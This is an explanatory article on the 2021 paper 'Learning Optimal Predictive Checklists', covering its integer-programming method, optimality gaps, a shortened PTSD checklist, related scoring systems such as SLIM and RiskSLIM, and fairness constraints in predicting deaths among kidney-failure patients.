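# "Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists" by Zhang, Morris, Ustun and Ghassemi

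## How the method learns a checklist from patient data

A predictive checklist is a short list of yes-or-no conditions, called items, that predicts whether a patient has an illness or will suffer some outcome. A nurse or doctor checks every item that applies to the patient and counts the checks. If the count reaches a fixed threshold, the prediction is positive. Such lists are popular in medicine because they fit on a printed sheet and require only counting.

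In 2021 Haoran Zhang, Quaid Morris, Berk Ustun and Marzyeh Ghassemi published a method that learns these checklists from patient records. Their paper, *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Zhang and Ghassemi worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Morris at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Ustun at the University of California, San Diego.

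Experts usually write medical checklists by hand, or statisticians fit a regression to patient data, drop the weaker variables and round the remaining coefficients. Zhang and colleagues argue that both methods make it hard to produce an accurate checklist because neither searches for the best one. They add that a checklist is a very simple model, so for some data no checklist may be accurate enough to use. If a checklist performs badly, the experts who wrote it cannot tell whether they chose the wrong items or whether no choice of items would have worked.

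Gormely (2021), in *Spotlight on Health at NeurIPS 2021*, an article for the Vector Institute, wrote that the method produces checklists "in hours instead of months". That is plausible for the computation, which Zhang and colleagues limited to 60 minutes per problem in their benchmark. But they did not time an expert panel for comparison, and people still have to propose the candidate items and agree to use the checklist.

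### Counting instead of weighting

Computer scientists call this kind of model an M-of-N rule. The checklist has N items and predicts the condition when at least M apply. One checklist that Zhang and colleagues learned has six items (N = 6): an admission in the past year, at least 14 bed days, a stay of eight days or more, chronic or uncontrolled pain, mood problems in the past five years, and substance abuse in the past month. If three or more apply (M = 3), it predicts that the patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Setting M to 1 gives an "any of these" rule, and setting it to N gives an "all of these" rule.

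Every item on the checklist counts the same, a practice known as unit weighting. It goes back to the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who in 1928 tried to predict which prisoners would break parole. According to Schuessler's *Parole Prediction* (1955), Burgess took the records of 3,000 men from three Illinois prisons and sorted them by 21 items, such as type of offense and number of associates. A man earned one point for each item that placed him in a group with a below-average violation rate. In Burgess's table, 1.5% of the men with 16 to 21 points had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points.

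Critics objected almost immediately that items should not all get equal points, because some are more informative than others. George Vold tested this objection in 1931 on 1,192 Minnesota cases and found that weighted and unweighted scores ranked the men in nearly the same order, with a correlation of .92.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave a reason for such results in his 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Regression weights estimated from few cases are unstable. Dawes wrote that fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. One of his examples used three facts about each of 111 graduate students to predict their teachers' later ratings of them. On cases outside the fitting sample, predictions with fitted weights had a correlation of .38 with the ratings, compared with .48 for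 equal weights.

This argument is weaker for the larger data sets that Zhang and colleagues used, which have thousands of patients and at most 50 underlying measurements. For these, unit weights are useful mainly because people can apply them by hand. Dawes also pointed out that equal weighting works when somebody has already picked good predictors and knows whether each one indicates higher or lower risk. This matters for checklists because, with the weights fixed at one, their performance depends entirely on the choice of items, the cut-offs inside them and the threshold M.

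The usual shortcut makes these choices indirectly. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, the analyst fits a logistic regression, a standard model that gives each variable its own weight, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Variables with positive weights become items, and those with negative weights become items in reversed form. The analyst then tries every possible M and repeats the process for different penalty strengths. The regression selects variables that work well with unequal weights, but the analyst then discards those weights, so the selected variables may not be the best ones for a checklist that counts every item equally.

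### Measuring mistakes

Burgess calculated his violation rates on the same men whose records had determined the points. Barkev Sanders later built a similar table from 5,683 federal prisoners and used it to score 2,838 men released in the following months. Schuessler recounts that the rates progressed in order in the original table but were erratic in the later group. Machine learning researchers guard against this by holding back some data when they fit a model. Training error is the share of wrong predictions on the data used for fitting, and test error is the share on the data held back.

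A checklist can make two kinds of error, which seldom matter equally in medicine. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with the condition that the checklist misses. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the condition that it flags. If 50 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and a checklist misses 10 of them and flags 95 of the other 950, its FNR is 20% and its FPR is 10%. Lowering M reduces the FNR but raises the FPR.

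### The integer program

Zhang and colleagues choose the items and the threshold M together, by directly minimizing the number of training mistakes. There are about 29 billion ways to choose eight items from 80 candidates, even before choosing M. They therefore state the task as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some or all unknowns must be whole numbers, and use a general-purpose solver. Ustun and Rudin (2014), in *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, had already written an integer program for M-of-N rules, as one case of a broader framework for simple models.

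The data form a table with a row for each patient and a column for each candidate item. An entry x is 1 if the item applies to the patient and 0 if it does not. For each candidate item there is an unknown λ, which is 1 if the item goes on the checklist and 0 if it stays off. The sum of the λ's is N. The threshold M is another unknown, a whole number between 1 and N. A patient's count of checked items is then

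c = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + …

and the prediction is positive when c is at least M.

The program also needs to know which predictions are wrong. Each patient gets a mistake indicator z, which must be 0 or 1. Solvers of this kind work with linear inequalities, so an inequality has to switch z on. For a patient who has the condition it is

B·z ≥ M − c

and for a patient who does not have it

B·z ≥ c − M + 1.

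B is a constant large enough that z = 1 always satisfies the inequality. Optimization researchers call this a "Big-M" constraint after their usual name for the constant, but M here is the checklist's threshold. If a patient with the condition has fewer than M checked items, M − c is at least 1, so z = 0 would violate the inequality and z must be 1. If the patient has M or more checked items, M − c is zero or negative, so z can be 0. The inequality for patients without the condition has an extra 1 because reaching the threshold exactly, with c = M, already counts as a mistake for them.

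The solver then minimizes

(missed patients) + W × (false positives) + a × N + b × M.

The number of false positives and the number of missed patients are each sums of the z's. W is the weight of a false positive relative to a missed patient. It is 1 by default, so the program minimizes unweighted training error.

The numbers a and b are small penalties that break ties. With n patients and d candidate items, Zhang and colleagues set a below 1/(n·d) and b below a/d. Even for the longest possible list, the penalties add up to less than one mistake in any data set of realistic size, so when W is 1 the solver never chooses a checklist with an extra mistake just to drop an item. Among equally accurate checklists, it picks the one with the smallest N, and among those the one with the smallest M. A small N means fewer items to look up, and a small M lets the user stop sooner, because M checked items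 settle the prediction.

An example with six patients and three candidate items shows how the parts work together. The three patients with the condition have item entries 110, 101 and 011, and the three without it have 100, 010 and 001. With n = 6 and d = 3, the penalties a = 0.05 and b = 0.01 satisfy the limits. By symmetry, it does not matter which single item or which pair goes on the list, so there are only six rules to compare.

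| Rule | Missed patients | False positives | Mistakes | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.06 |
| 1 of 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.11 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.12 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.16 |
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.18 |

The rule "2 of 3" makes no mistakes, while every rule with M = 1 makes at least two. The number of checked items separates the ill from the healthy, which no single item does. If the user allows at most two items, three kinds of rule tie for the fewest mistakes, with two each, and the penalties break the tie in favor of a single-item rule.

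Two examples show how the constraints work. In the first, patient 011 has the condition and the checklist consists of the first item alone. The count c is 0 and M is 1, so the constraint is B·z ≥ 1 and z must be 1, meaning that the checklist misses this patient. In the second, patient 100 does not have the condition and the checklist is "2 of 3". The count is 1, so the right side of the constraint is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. Here z can be 0, and the solver sets it to 0 because it is minimizing mistakes.

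### Cut-offs and added requirements

Ages and blood values in patient records have to be turned into yes-or-no items before a checklist can use them. A common practice is to fix one cut-off in advance, for instance at the median. Zhang and colleagues instead let the integer program choose the cut-off, an approach called adaptive binarization. The user supplies several candidate items for each measurement, such as "age 50 or over", "age 66 or over" and "age 75 or over", and adds the constraint that their λ's sum to at most 1, so the checklist includes at most one of them. Without the constraint, a checklist could include both "age 50 or over" and "age 66 or over", and age would count twice for a patient of 70.

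The candidates can come from clinical standards, where these exist, or from an automatic procedure. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used the four values that divide the patients into fifths as cut-offs. For a variable with unordered categories, they made one candidate item per category. Because a λ can only be 0 or 1, the program cannot subtract a point, so if a low value is the warning sign, there must be a candidate item for low values, such as "blood pH 7.29 or lower". The program could consider every possible cut-off in the data, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this may lead to overfitting, where the checklist fits chance patterns in the training data.

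Since the model is a set of inequalities, a user can impose requirements by adding more inequalities. The simplest is a size limit, such as N ≤ 8. The rule "if the checklist asks about coughing, it must also ask about fever" becomes λ_fever ≥ λ_coughing. The same approach can force a positive prediction for every patient who has both symptoms.

Limits on errors are also linear, because the program already counts both kinds of mistake. With 500 healthy patients in the data, capping the FPR at 10% means allowing at most 50 false positives. A hospital most concerned about missed cases can cap the FNR at 20% and set W very high, so the solver looks for the lowest FPR within that cap. Counting errors separately for each group of patients allows fairness constraints. All these limits apply only to the training data, so a checklist that meets a 20% cap there may exceed it among new patients.

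Each requirement narrows the set of allowed checklists, so adding one can't make the best allowed checklist more accurate on the training data. Comparing the best checklists with and without a requirement shows how much it reduces training accuracy, provided the solver has finished both searches.

### The optimality gap

Solvers such as the commercial CPLEX and the open-source CBC, both of which work with the paper's Python package, use branch and bound. The solver picks an undecided item and splits the problem into two branches, one with the item on the checklist and one with it off. For each branch, it calculates a value that the objective cannot fall below, typically by letting the unknowns take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier to solve. If that value is no better than the objective value of the best checklist found so far, the solver discards the branch without checking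 the lists in it.

A large constant B puts the lower bound far below the true value. When z can be a fraction, a patient whom the checklist misses by one item needs only z = 1/B, so a whole mistake counts as a small part of one. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend setting B to the smallest value that is still valid for each patient.

When time runs out, the solver returns the best checklist it has found and the highest lower bound it has proved. The optimality gap combines the two:

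gap = 1 − (lower bound ÷ best value found).

A gap of zero means that the checklist is provably the best one allowed. Suppose the solver returns a checklist with 100 training mistakes and a gap of 30%. The lower bound is then 70, so no allowed checklist makes fewer than 70 mistakes on these data. If the clinic can tolerate at most 60, no allowed checklist is good enough, and more computing will not change that. The developers can relax a constraint, move to a more complex model or give up. If the clinic can tolerate 80, there may be an acceptable checklist that the solver has not found, or there may be none.

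Zhang and colleagues present the gap as a way to learn that "a sufficiently accurate checklist does not exist". This conclusion follows only when the lower bound is above the tolerable error. A large gap is not evidence that a better checklist exists. In the example with six patients and at most two items, suppose a solver had found a one-item checklist that makes two mistakes and had proved only that every checklist makes at least one. Ignoring the tiny penalties, the gap would be 50%, even though no better checklist exists.

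Even when the gap is small, the guarantee covers only training error, so a checklist with slightly more training mistakes could do better on new patients. It also holds only for the candidate items and constraints in the program, so adding a new blood test or another age cut-off could allow a checklist with an error below the old bound. If W differs from 1, the bound applies to the weighted total of mistakes rather than their number.

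### Two ways to speed up the search

The gap shrinks as the solver finds better checklists and proves higher lower bounds. Zhang and colleagues add two techniques to help the solver.

A fast heuristic gives the solver decent checklists to start from. It builds a checklist greedily, adding the item that gains the most at each step. The number of ill patients caught is a poor measure of gain. With M = 2, a patient is caught only if at least two items are checked, so no first item catches anyone and the heuristic would have no basis for choosing one. It instead gives each ill patient one point per checked item, up to M points, and adds up the points. "Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists" describes this total as the number of patients covered by at least M items, but its formula gives partial credit. In the example with M = 2, the first two items earn four points, two from patient 110 and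 one each from 101 and 011, although they catch only patient 110. All three items earn six points and catch all three patients.

Partial credit makes the total submodular, which means that an item never adds more to a long list than it would to a shorter list contained in it. Greedy methods have guarantees for such functions. "Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists" adapts one that, under the paper's settings, reaches at least 1/5.2 of the best possible score, or about 19%. This guarantee is weak, and it applies to the points rather than to the number of patients caught.

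To restrain false positives, the heuristic counts the healthy patients to whom each item applies and keeps the sum of these counts within a limit. This sum is also only a stand-in for the number of false positives. In the example, three healthy patients have one item each, so the sum is three, but "2 of 3" flags none of them. A limit of two would have excluded this perfect checklist. The method therefore runs the heuristic for every M and for several limits, which is practical because a run can finish within a second. A good starting checklist lets the solver discard poor branches early. On a heart disease data set, with at most six items and M at most 2, the solver reached a provably optimal checklist sooner when given such a start.

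The other technique, which Zhang and colleagues call a path algorithm, solves small problems before large ones. It begins with one item and M = 1, then allows two items with M at most 1, then two items with M at most 2, and so on. Each problem starts from the best checklist found so far that fits its limits. If the solver proves that the solution to a small problem is optimal, the algorithm excludes the checklists that problem covered from later searches. In the example, by the time the limits reach three items and M = 2, the earlier steps have covered every checklist with one or two items and every rule where M = 1, so only "2 of 3" is left to check.

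For a maximum of eight items, the path consists of 36 problems, and the user also sees how much each additional item improves performance. A variant gradually loosens the cap on the FNR to produce checklists with different trade-offs between missed patients and false positives. The saving in computation depends on the solver finishing the small problems. If it runs out of time on one, its best checklist still serves as a starting point, but the algorithm cannot rule out the checklists the solver did not examine.

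## A shorter PTSD questionnaire, and the scoring systems behind the method

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by shortening the PCL-5, a questionnaire for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Its 20 questions cover the 20 symptoms of PTSD in DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry. Patients rate each symptom on a five-step scale: not at all, a little bit, moderately, quite a bit or extremely.

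Trauma centers could use a shorter version. The American College of Surgeons' trauma committee, which accredits them, has recommended PTSD assessment for their patients. But Geier, Larsen and deRoon-Cassini say in *Making PTSD Screening More Likely by Identifying Abbreviated Versions of the PCL-5* that 20 questions are still too many for a busy trauma ward. Shields, Korol and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Brief Mental Health Disorder Screening Questionnaires and Use with Public Safety Personnel* that the questionnaire takes about 5 to 10 minutes. Zhang and colleagues say it takes some patients over 10 minutes, which is a problem for studies that give it alongside many other tests.

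A symptom counts toward the diagnosis if the patient rates it "moderately" or higher. The questions form four clusters: B (reliving the event, five questions), C (avoiding reminders of it, two), D (negative changes in thoughts and feelings, seven) and E (irritability and constant alertness, six). A patient gets a provisional diagnosis with at least one symptom each from B and C, and at least two each from D and E. The diagnosis is only provisional because the gold standard is a structured interview with a clinician, according to the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies' page *PTSD Checklist for DSM-5*.

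The rule is equivalent to four small checklists (1 of 5, 1 of 2, 2 of 7 and 2 of 6) that must all be positive. No single checklist can reproduce it, even with all 20 symptoms as items. M could be at most 6, because six symptoms correctly spread across the clusters are enough for a diagnosis. But then six symptoms from cluster D alone would also be enough, which the rule does not allow.

### The eight-item version

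The data came from AURORA, a study of US patients who visited an emergency department after a traumatic event. The data covered 873 patients, 36.7% of whom met the PCL-5 rule. Each question was turned into four candidate items, one for each cut-off from "a little bit" to "extremely", for a total of 80. Zhang and colleagues fitted the checklist on 80% of the patients and held back the rest.

They considered a missed case worse than a false alarm, so they asked for the lowest FPR among checklists with a training FNR of at most 5%. The checklist could use at most eight questions, with one cut-off for each. The solver returned a checklist that predicts PTSD when at least four of these eight items apply:

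| Symptom | Lowest answer that counts | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated disturbing dreams | Moderately | B |
| Avoiding thinking about the experience | Moderately | C |
| Avoiding activities or situations | Moderately | C |
| Blame for the experience | A little bit | D |
| Loss of interest in activities | Moderately | D |
| Feeling distant or cut off | Quite a bit | D |
| Trouble experiencing positive feelings | Moderately | D |
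| Irritable or angry outbursts | Moderately | E |

On the training data it had an FPR of 6.6%, an FNR of 4.7% and an accuracy of 94.1%. On the test data the FPR was 10.8%, the FNR 6.3% and the accuracy 90.9%. At every length Zhang and colleagues tried, their checklists had a lower FPR than those from the regression shortcut.

The test FNR is slightly above the 5% limit, which applied only to training. The published rates correspond to 4 missed cases among 64 patients with PTSD and 12 false positives among 111 patients without it. With one fewer missed case, the FNR would have been 4.7%. Because the FNR is estimated from only 64 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%.

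Researchers also use the PCL-5 to estimate how common PTSD is in a group. The shorter checklist gives a higher estimate than the full rule, flagging about 41% of the test patients instead of about 37%.

The optimality gap was 70.8%. Since the solver was in effect minimizing only false positives, this gap means it had not ruled out a checklist with a training FPR as low as about 1.9%.

For their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fitted another checklist to the PTSD data, this time minimizing the total number of mistakes. It was again a "4 of 8" rule and kept seven of the eight questions, but four of those had different cut-offs. It would therefore be unwise to read medical meaning into answers such as "a little bit" of blame or "quite a bit" of distance. Zhang and colleagues also warn against treating the items as causes, or "drivers", of PTSD.

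### Agreement with the full questionnaire

The checklist's accuracy is its agreement with the PCL-5 rule, not with a clinician's diagnosis. Applying the rule to all 20 answers would produce no errors by this standard, so the checklist's errors measure only what is lost by asking fewer questions. The PCL-5 itself makes errors when compared with clinical interviews, and *PTSD assessment in Ukrainian refugees using the PCL-5* describes its sensitivity and specificity as varying strongly with the population. The patients in AURORA also answered the whole questionnaire, and some might answer differently if they saw only eight questions.

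The checklist and the PCL-5 rule can disagree. Suppose a patient checks only the four cluster D items: blame, loss of interest, feeling cut off and trouble experiencing positive feelings. The checklist flags this patient because four checks are enough. The PCL-5 rule cannot, because it requires an avoidance symptom from cluster C. Both cluster C questions are on the checklist with the same cut-off that the PCL-5 uses, and the patient has checked neither.

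The opposite error is also possible. A patient may have flashbacks, one avoidance symptom, and two symptoms each from clusters D and E that are not on the short list. This patient meets the PCL-5 rule but has only one item checked.

### Scoring systems with small whole-number points

The integer program that produces the checklist is a special case of one that Ustun had developed with Cynthia Rudin for scoring systems. These models add small whole-number points for a few patient characteristics. Doctors use one well-known example, CHADS₂, to estimate the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. A panel of experts chose these points. The developers of SAPS II, a score for intensive care, got their points by multiplying regression coefficients by 10 and rounding them.

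Ustun, Tracà and Rudin (2013), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Predictive Scoring Systems*, proposed learning the points directly, with a method called SLIM. In the version that Ustun and Rudin (2015) describe in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, the solver minimizes

(mistakes ÷ patients) + C × (characteristics used) + ε × (total size of the points).

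The points must be whole numbers from a fixed range, such as −10 to 10. C is the penalty for each characteristic included. If C is 0.01, SLIM includes another characteristic only if doing so lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. The number ε is so small that it only breaks ties. Without it, a score with two points for each of two symptoms and a matching threshold would be just as good as one with a single point for each.

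Ustun and Rudin worked with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, using SLIM and the records of 1,922 patients to build a screening score for sleep apnea. The doctors wanted a false positive rate of at most 20%, at most five characteristics, and no points that contradicted known risk factors. After an hour of computing, SLIM produced a model that gives four points for an age of 60 or over, four for high blood pressure, two for a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, two more for a BMI of at least 40, and minus six for women. The model predicts sleep apnea when the total is above 1.

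In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a different part of the data, SLIM detected 61.4% of cases with an FPR of 20.9%, again slightly over the limit. Only two of the eight other methods met all three requirements. One of them, the lasso, a regression method, detected 29.3% of cases, but its FPR was only 8.6%. The elastic net is a closer comparison because its FPR was 18.8%, and it detected 44.2%.

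Even a score this short is easy to misread. The collaborators restated it in words as a separate rule for each sex, and their rule for women requires a BMI of at least 40 and either high blood pressure or an age of 60 or over. But the score flags a woman over 60 with high blood pressure whatever her weight, because she gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 points.

### The checklist as a special case

SLIM becomes a checklist method when each item can only be worth 0 or 1 point, and the threshold is then M. Ustun and Rudin included this case in their 2015 paper, with a "5 of 8" rule for classifying breast tumors from biopsy measurements. The rule had a test error of 4.8%, compared with 3.4% for a SLIM score on the same data. Equal points may not account for the whole difference, because the rule also reduced every measurement to whether it was 3 or more.

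A checklist has no negative points, but reversing an item can replace them. For example, adding a point for men and raising the threshold by one has the same effect as subtracting a point for women. Giving every item equal weight, however, can change predictions. Suppose a checklist for sleep apnea requires at least two of these four items: male, age 60 or over, high blood pressure, and a BMI of at least 30. It flags women with a BMI from 30 to just under 40 who are either 60 or over or have high blood pressure, but not both. The SLIM score does not flag these women, but it agrees with the checklist in all other cases.

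In return, the search is much smaller. With 20 items, a checklist has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible selections. If each item can instead have any whole number of points from −5 to 5, there are 11²⁰ assignments, about 670 billion billion. These counts are only a rough guide to computing time, because solvers discard most candidates without examining them. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in the tutorial *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* that the quality of the relaxation, the version of the problem that allows fractional values, often predicts difficulty better than the number of variables does.

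The checklist program is also simpler to write. SLIM needs extra variables to record whether each characteristic has any points and how large those points are. On a checklist, the sum of the λ's already gives the number of items.

Zhang and colleagues use the saving for other features, mainly adaptive binarization. In the PTSD problem, each question is either left off the checklist or included with one of four cut-offs. With 20 questions, that makes 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion, and the limit of eight questions reduces them to about 9.7 billion. The large gap shows that this was still too many for the solver to prove which was best in the time available.

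### From yes-or-no predictions to risks

Both SLIM and the checklist method count mistakes at a single threshold. A doctor may want to know whether a patient's risk is 15% or 85%, and hospitals may want to choose different thresholds. For this purpose Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, developed RiskSLIM, which appeared in journal form in 2019. It also assigns small whole-number points, but it converts the total score s, which includes a fixed starting value, into a risk:

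risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)).

A score of 0 means a risk of 50%, a score of 1 about 73%, and a score of −2 about 12%.

RiskSLIM minimizes the logistic loss, which penalizes a prediction more the further it is from the truth. If a patient has the condition, a predicted risk of 45% gives a loss of 0.8 and one of 10% gives a loss of 2.3. SLIM only counts mistakes, so with a threshold of 50% it would count each of these as one mistake. The aim of RiskSLIM is calibration, meaning that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the condition.

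The logistic loss is curved, so a solver for linear problems cannot handle it directly. In RiskSLIM, Ustun and Rudin approximate it from below with flat pieces, adding more of them during a single branch-and-bound search. Earlier algorithms of this type solved the whole approximate problem again after each addition, and they stalled when the points had to be whole numbers.

A clinic could also estimate the risk for each count of checked items by recording how many patients with that count have the condition, much as Burgess did for parolees. But the program selects items to separate patients at M, which doesn't ensure that seven checks mean a higher risk than five.

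### The four-question short form

Two years before the checklist paper, Ustun had worked on another short PCL-5. In *Developing an optimal short-form of the PTSD Checklist for DSM-5 (PCL-5)* (2019), Zuromski, Ustun and colleagues fitted scales of one to eight questions to answers from 8,917 participants in a US Army study. They compared exploratory factor analysis, which groups related questions; stepwise regression, which selects questions one at a time; and a new machine learning method for finding an optimal scale with whole-number points. Like Zhang and colleagues, they tried to reproduce the diagnosis from the full PCL-5.

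The researchers tested the best scales on a separate sample of 11,728 people and recommended one with whole-number points and four questions selected by stepwise regression. The optimization method was also a candidate, so this is some evidence that a simple heuristic can be good enough when there are only 20 questions to choose from and thousands of respondents.

Several of the four-question scales performed almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.984 and 0.994. AUC is the probability that a random person with the diagnosis scores higher than a random person without it. Zuromski and colleagues chose among the scales by comparing their net benefit over a range of thresholds. Net benefit weighs correct detections against false alarms.

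These figures do not show that the four-question scale is better than the eight-item checklist, even though they look better. The scale's AUC summarizes every threshold, so it can't be compared directly with the checklist's FPR and FNR, which describe only one. The soldiers and the emergency patients may also have differed in how common and severe their symptoms were. The scale could give different points for graded answers, while each checklist item is only checked or unchecked. A fair comparison would apply both to the same people, with the scale's threshold set to match the checklist's FNR.

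Shields and colleagues reviewed brief questionnaires for five common mental disorders to find validated ones with as few questions as possible. For PTSD, they recommend the short-form PCL-5 for screening police officers, firefighters, paramedics and other public safety workers.

### Clinical use and newer scoring systems

RiskSLIM has had several medical applications. Ustun and Rudin list a screening tool for adult attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and 2HELPS2B, a score for seizure risk in intensive care that grew out of work with Massachusetts General Hospital. Clinicians' help in building a score is a good sign that they might use it, but showing that patients benefit would take a comparison of care with and without the score.

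Morrison, Ustun and colleagues used RiskSLIM to shorten a 15-question form about distorted thinking (*Optimized short-forms of the Cognitive Distortions Questionnaire*, 2022). They fitted the short versions to data from 906 US undergraduates and tested them on five other groups, including students and depressed patients in Brazil and psychiatric outpatients in Turkey. The nine-question version accounted for 90.4% to 93.6% of the variation in the full score, and the five-question version for 78.2% to 85.5%. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the full score includes the answers to the short form. Even so, the test covered three countries, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested their PTSD checklist only on held-back patients from the study that supplied the training data. They did not try it in a clinic, and they warn that introducing such a model requires "careful negotiation at the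 personal and institutional level".

Researchers are still developing new ways to learn scoring systems. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that better algorithms and hardware have together made leading solvers for linear problems with whole-number unknowns a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. They still count scalability among the main difficulties. They also note that many models often predict about equally well, as the four-question PTSD scales did, so developers can choose among them for other qualities, such as simplicity or fairness.

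Shiina, Ikeda and Takano (2026), in *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization*, place SLIM, RiskSLIM and the checklist method in a single line of research. None of the three maximizes AUC, although researchers often judge scoring systems by it. They therefore maximize a lower bound on the AUC that a linear program can handle. Their scoring systems often had a higher AUC than those from stepwise and penalized regression, and took at most a few minutes to compute. Their program limits the number of questions rather than the number of answers that earn points, so "moderately" and "extremely" can earn different points on the same question, whereas either answer counts as one check on the PTSD checklist.

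## Fairness constraints in predicting death among patients with kidney failure

The 5% limit on missed cases in the PTSD problem applied to all patients together. A checklist can meet such a limit and still miss far more cases in one group than in another. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem by predicting which intensive-care patients with kidney failure would die in hospital.

The data covered 1,722 patients who had received continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis that runs around the clock. Of these patients, 51.1% died before leaving hospital. The measurements included each patient's age, the latest laboratory results before dialysis began, the hours already spent in intensive care and a score for organ failure at admission.

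Zhang and colleagues fitted the checklists on 80% of the patients and held back the rest. They minimized the FPR, here the share of survivors whom the checklist flags, while keeping the training FNR at or below 20%, reasoning that failing to predict a death is often worse than a false alarm. Whether it is worse depends on what doctors do with the prediction. If it prompts closer monitoring, a false alarm takes up staff time, but if it leads them to stop treatment, a false alarm could kill a patient who would have lived.

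The first checklist met the limit with a training FNR of 20.0%. But it missed 33.3% of the deaths among Black men, and its FPR ranged from 35.2% for White women to 59.5% for Black women.

### Limits for six groups

Zhang and colleagues then fitted a second checklist with extra constraints for six groups (men and women who were White, Black or of another race). The FPRs of any two groups could differ by at most 15 percentage points, a type of constraint they call "group fairness". No group could have an FNR above 20%, which they call "minimax fairness" because it caps the error rate of the worst group.

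An absolute difference is not linear, so the program needs two inequalities for each pair of groups. For groups g and h they are

FPR of g − FPR of h ≤ 0.15

FPR of h − FPR of g ≤ 0.15.

If the rates are 60% and 38%, the two differences are 22 and −22 points, so one of the inequalities fails. Both inequalities are linear because the number of survivors in each group is fixed. Six groups form 15 pairs, which makes 30 inequalities, and the FNR caps add six more.

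The caps are rounded up to whole patients. In a group with 24 deaths, a 20% cap on the FNR works out to 4.8 deaths, so the checklist can miss five, which is an FNR of 20.8%.

Earlier methods for fair classification often replaced the number of mistakes with a convex approximation, which is smoother and easier to optimize. One example is the total amount by which wrongly flagged people exceed the threshold. Suppose two groups each have ten healthy people. In the first group, two people exceed the threshold by one point each, and in the second, one person exceeds it by two points. The totals are equal, but the false positive rates are 20% and 10%. Zhang and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by counting the mistakes directly.

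The program needs another constraint to count mistakes correctly. As printed, only the minimization keeps a patient's mistake indicator z at 0 when the prediction is correct. With a limit on the difference in error rates between groups, the solver may set z to 1 anyway, because counting a nonexistent false positive in the group with the lower FPR reduces the calculated gap. For a patient without the condition, the inequality B·(1 − z) ≥ M − c prevents this. The published checklist's reported error rates meet the limit, so the problem does not affect that result.

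### The two checklists

| Measurement | Without fairness limits | With fairness limits |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 66 or over | not used |
| AST (a liver enzyme) | 162.6 IU/L or more | not used |
| ALT (another liver enzyme) | not used | 16 IU/L or more |
| Blood pH | 7.29 or lower | 7.22 or lower |
| Bicarbonate | not used | 17 mmol/L or lower |
| Average size of red blood cells | 99 fl or more | not used |
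| Variation in red blood cell size | 19.2% or more | 19.2% or more |
| Platelets | 65,000 per µL or fewer | not used |
| Norepinephrine (a drug that raises blood pressure) | 0.1 mcg/kg/min or more | 0.1 mcg/kg/min or more |
| Time in intensive care | 14.1 hours or more | 117.3 hours or more |
| **Checked items needed** | **3 of 8** | **2 of 6** |

An ALT of 16 is normal in healthy adults, so most of these patients probably check that item. For them, any one of the other five items is enough to predict death. This helps explain why the second checklist flags so many survivors.

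The next table gives the error rates in percent. The first number in each cell is for the checklist without fairness constraints, and the second is for the checklist with them.

| Group | Training FNR | Training FPR | Test FNR | Test FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 18.3 → 17.9 | 50.2 → 54.5 | 21.3 → 22.7 | 45.5 → 52.7 |
| White women | 18.7 → 18.0 | 35.2 → 50.3 | 16.2 → 16.2 | 46.0 → 52.0 |
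| Black men | 33.3 → 12.5 | 42.9 → 42.9 | 62.5 → 37.5 | 70.0 → 70.0 |
| Black women | 15.2 → 12.1 | 59.5 → 56.8 | 25.0 → 50.0 | 100.0 → 83.3 |
| Other men | 21.0 → 18.1 | 38.4 → 50.5 | 16.7 → 8.3 | 50.0 → 45.0 |
| Other women | 23.2 → 17.9 | 46.3 → 55.6 | 28.0 → 16.0 | 73.3 → 66.7 |
| All patients | 20.0 → 17.5 | 43.9 → 52.2 | 22.2 → 19.6 | 52.6 → 55.1 |

On the training data, the second checklist met every limit. Its largest FPR difference was 13.9 points, and its worst group FNR was 18.1%. The overall training FPR rose by 8.3 points. The true increase due to the fairness limits may be larger or smaller, because the solver probably did not finish its searches. In the benchmark on the same patients, without fairness limits, the solver stopped with an optimality gap of 82.4%.

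The second checklist exceeded both limits on the test data. Zhang and colleagues point out that the FPR gap between Black women and White men fell from 54.5 to 30.6 points. But the second checklist's largest gap, between Black women and men in the "Other" group, was 38.3 points, more than twice the limit. The highest FNR for any group fell from 62.5%, for Black men under the first checklist, to 50%, for Black women under the second, but the cap was 20%.

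### A few patients in each group

Zhang and colleagues do not list the number of test patients in each group, but the numbers can be inferred from the percentages. An FNR of 62.5% fits five missed deaths out of eight, and an FPR of 83.3% fits five false positives out of six. Group sizes that reproduce all the published test rates, including the overall ones, add up to 345 patients, the expected size of the test set. They include eight deaths and six survivors among Black women, eight deaths and ten survivors among Black men, and 75 deaths and 55 survivors among White men.

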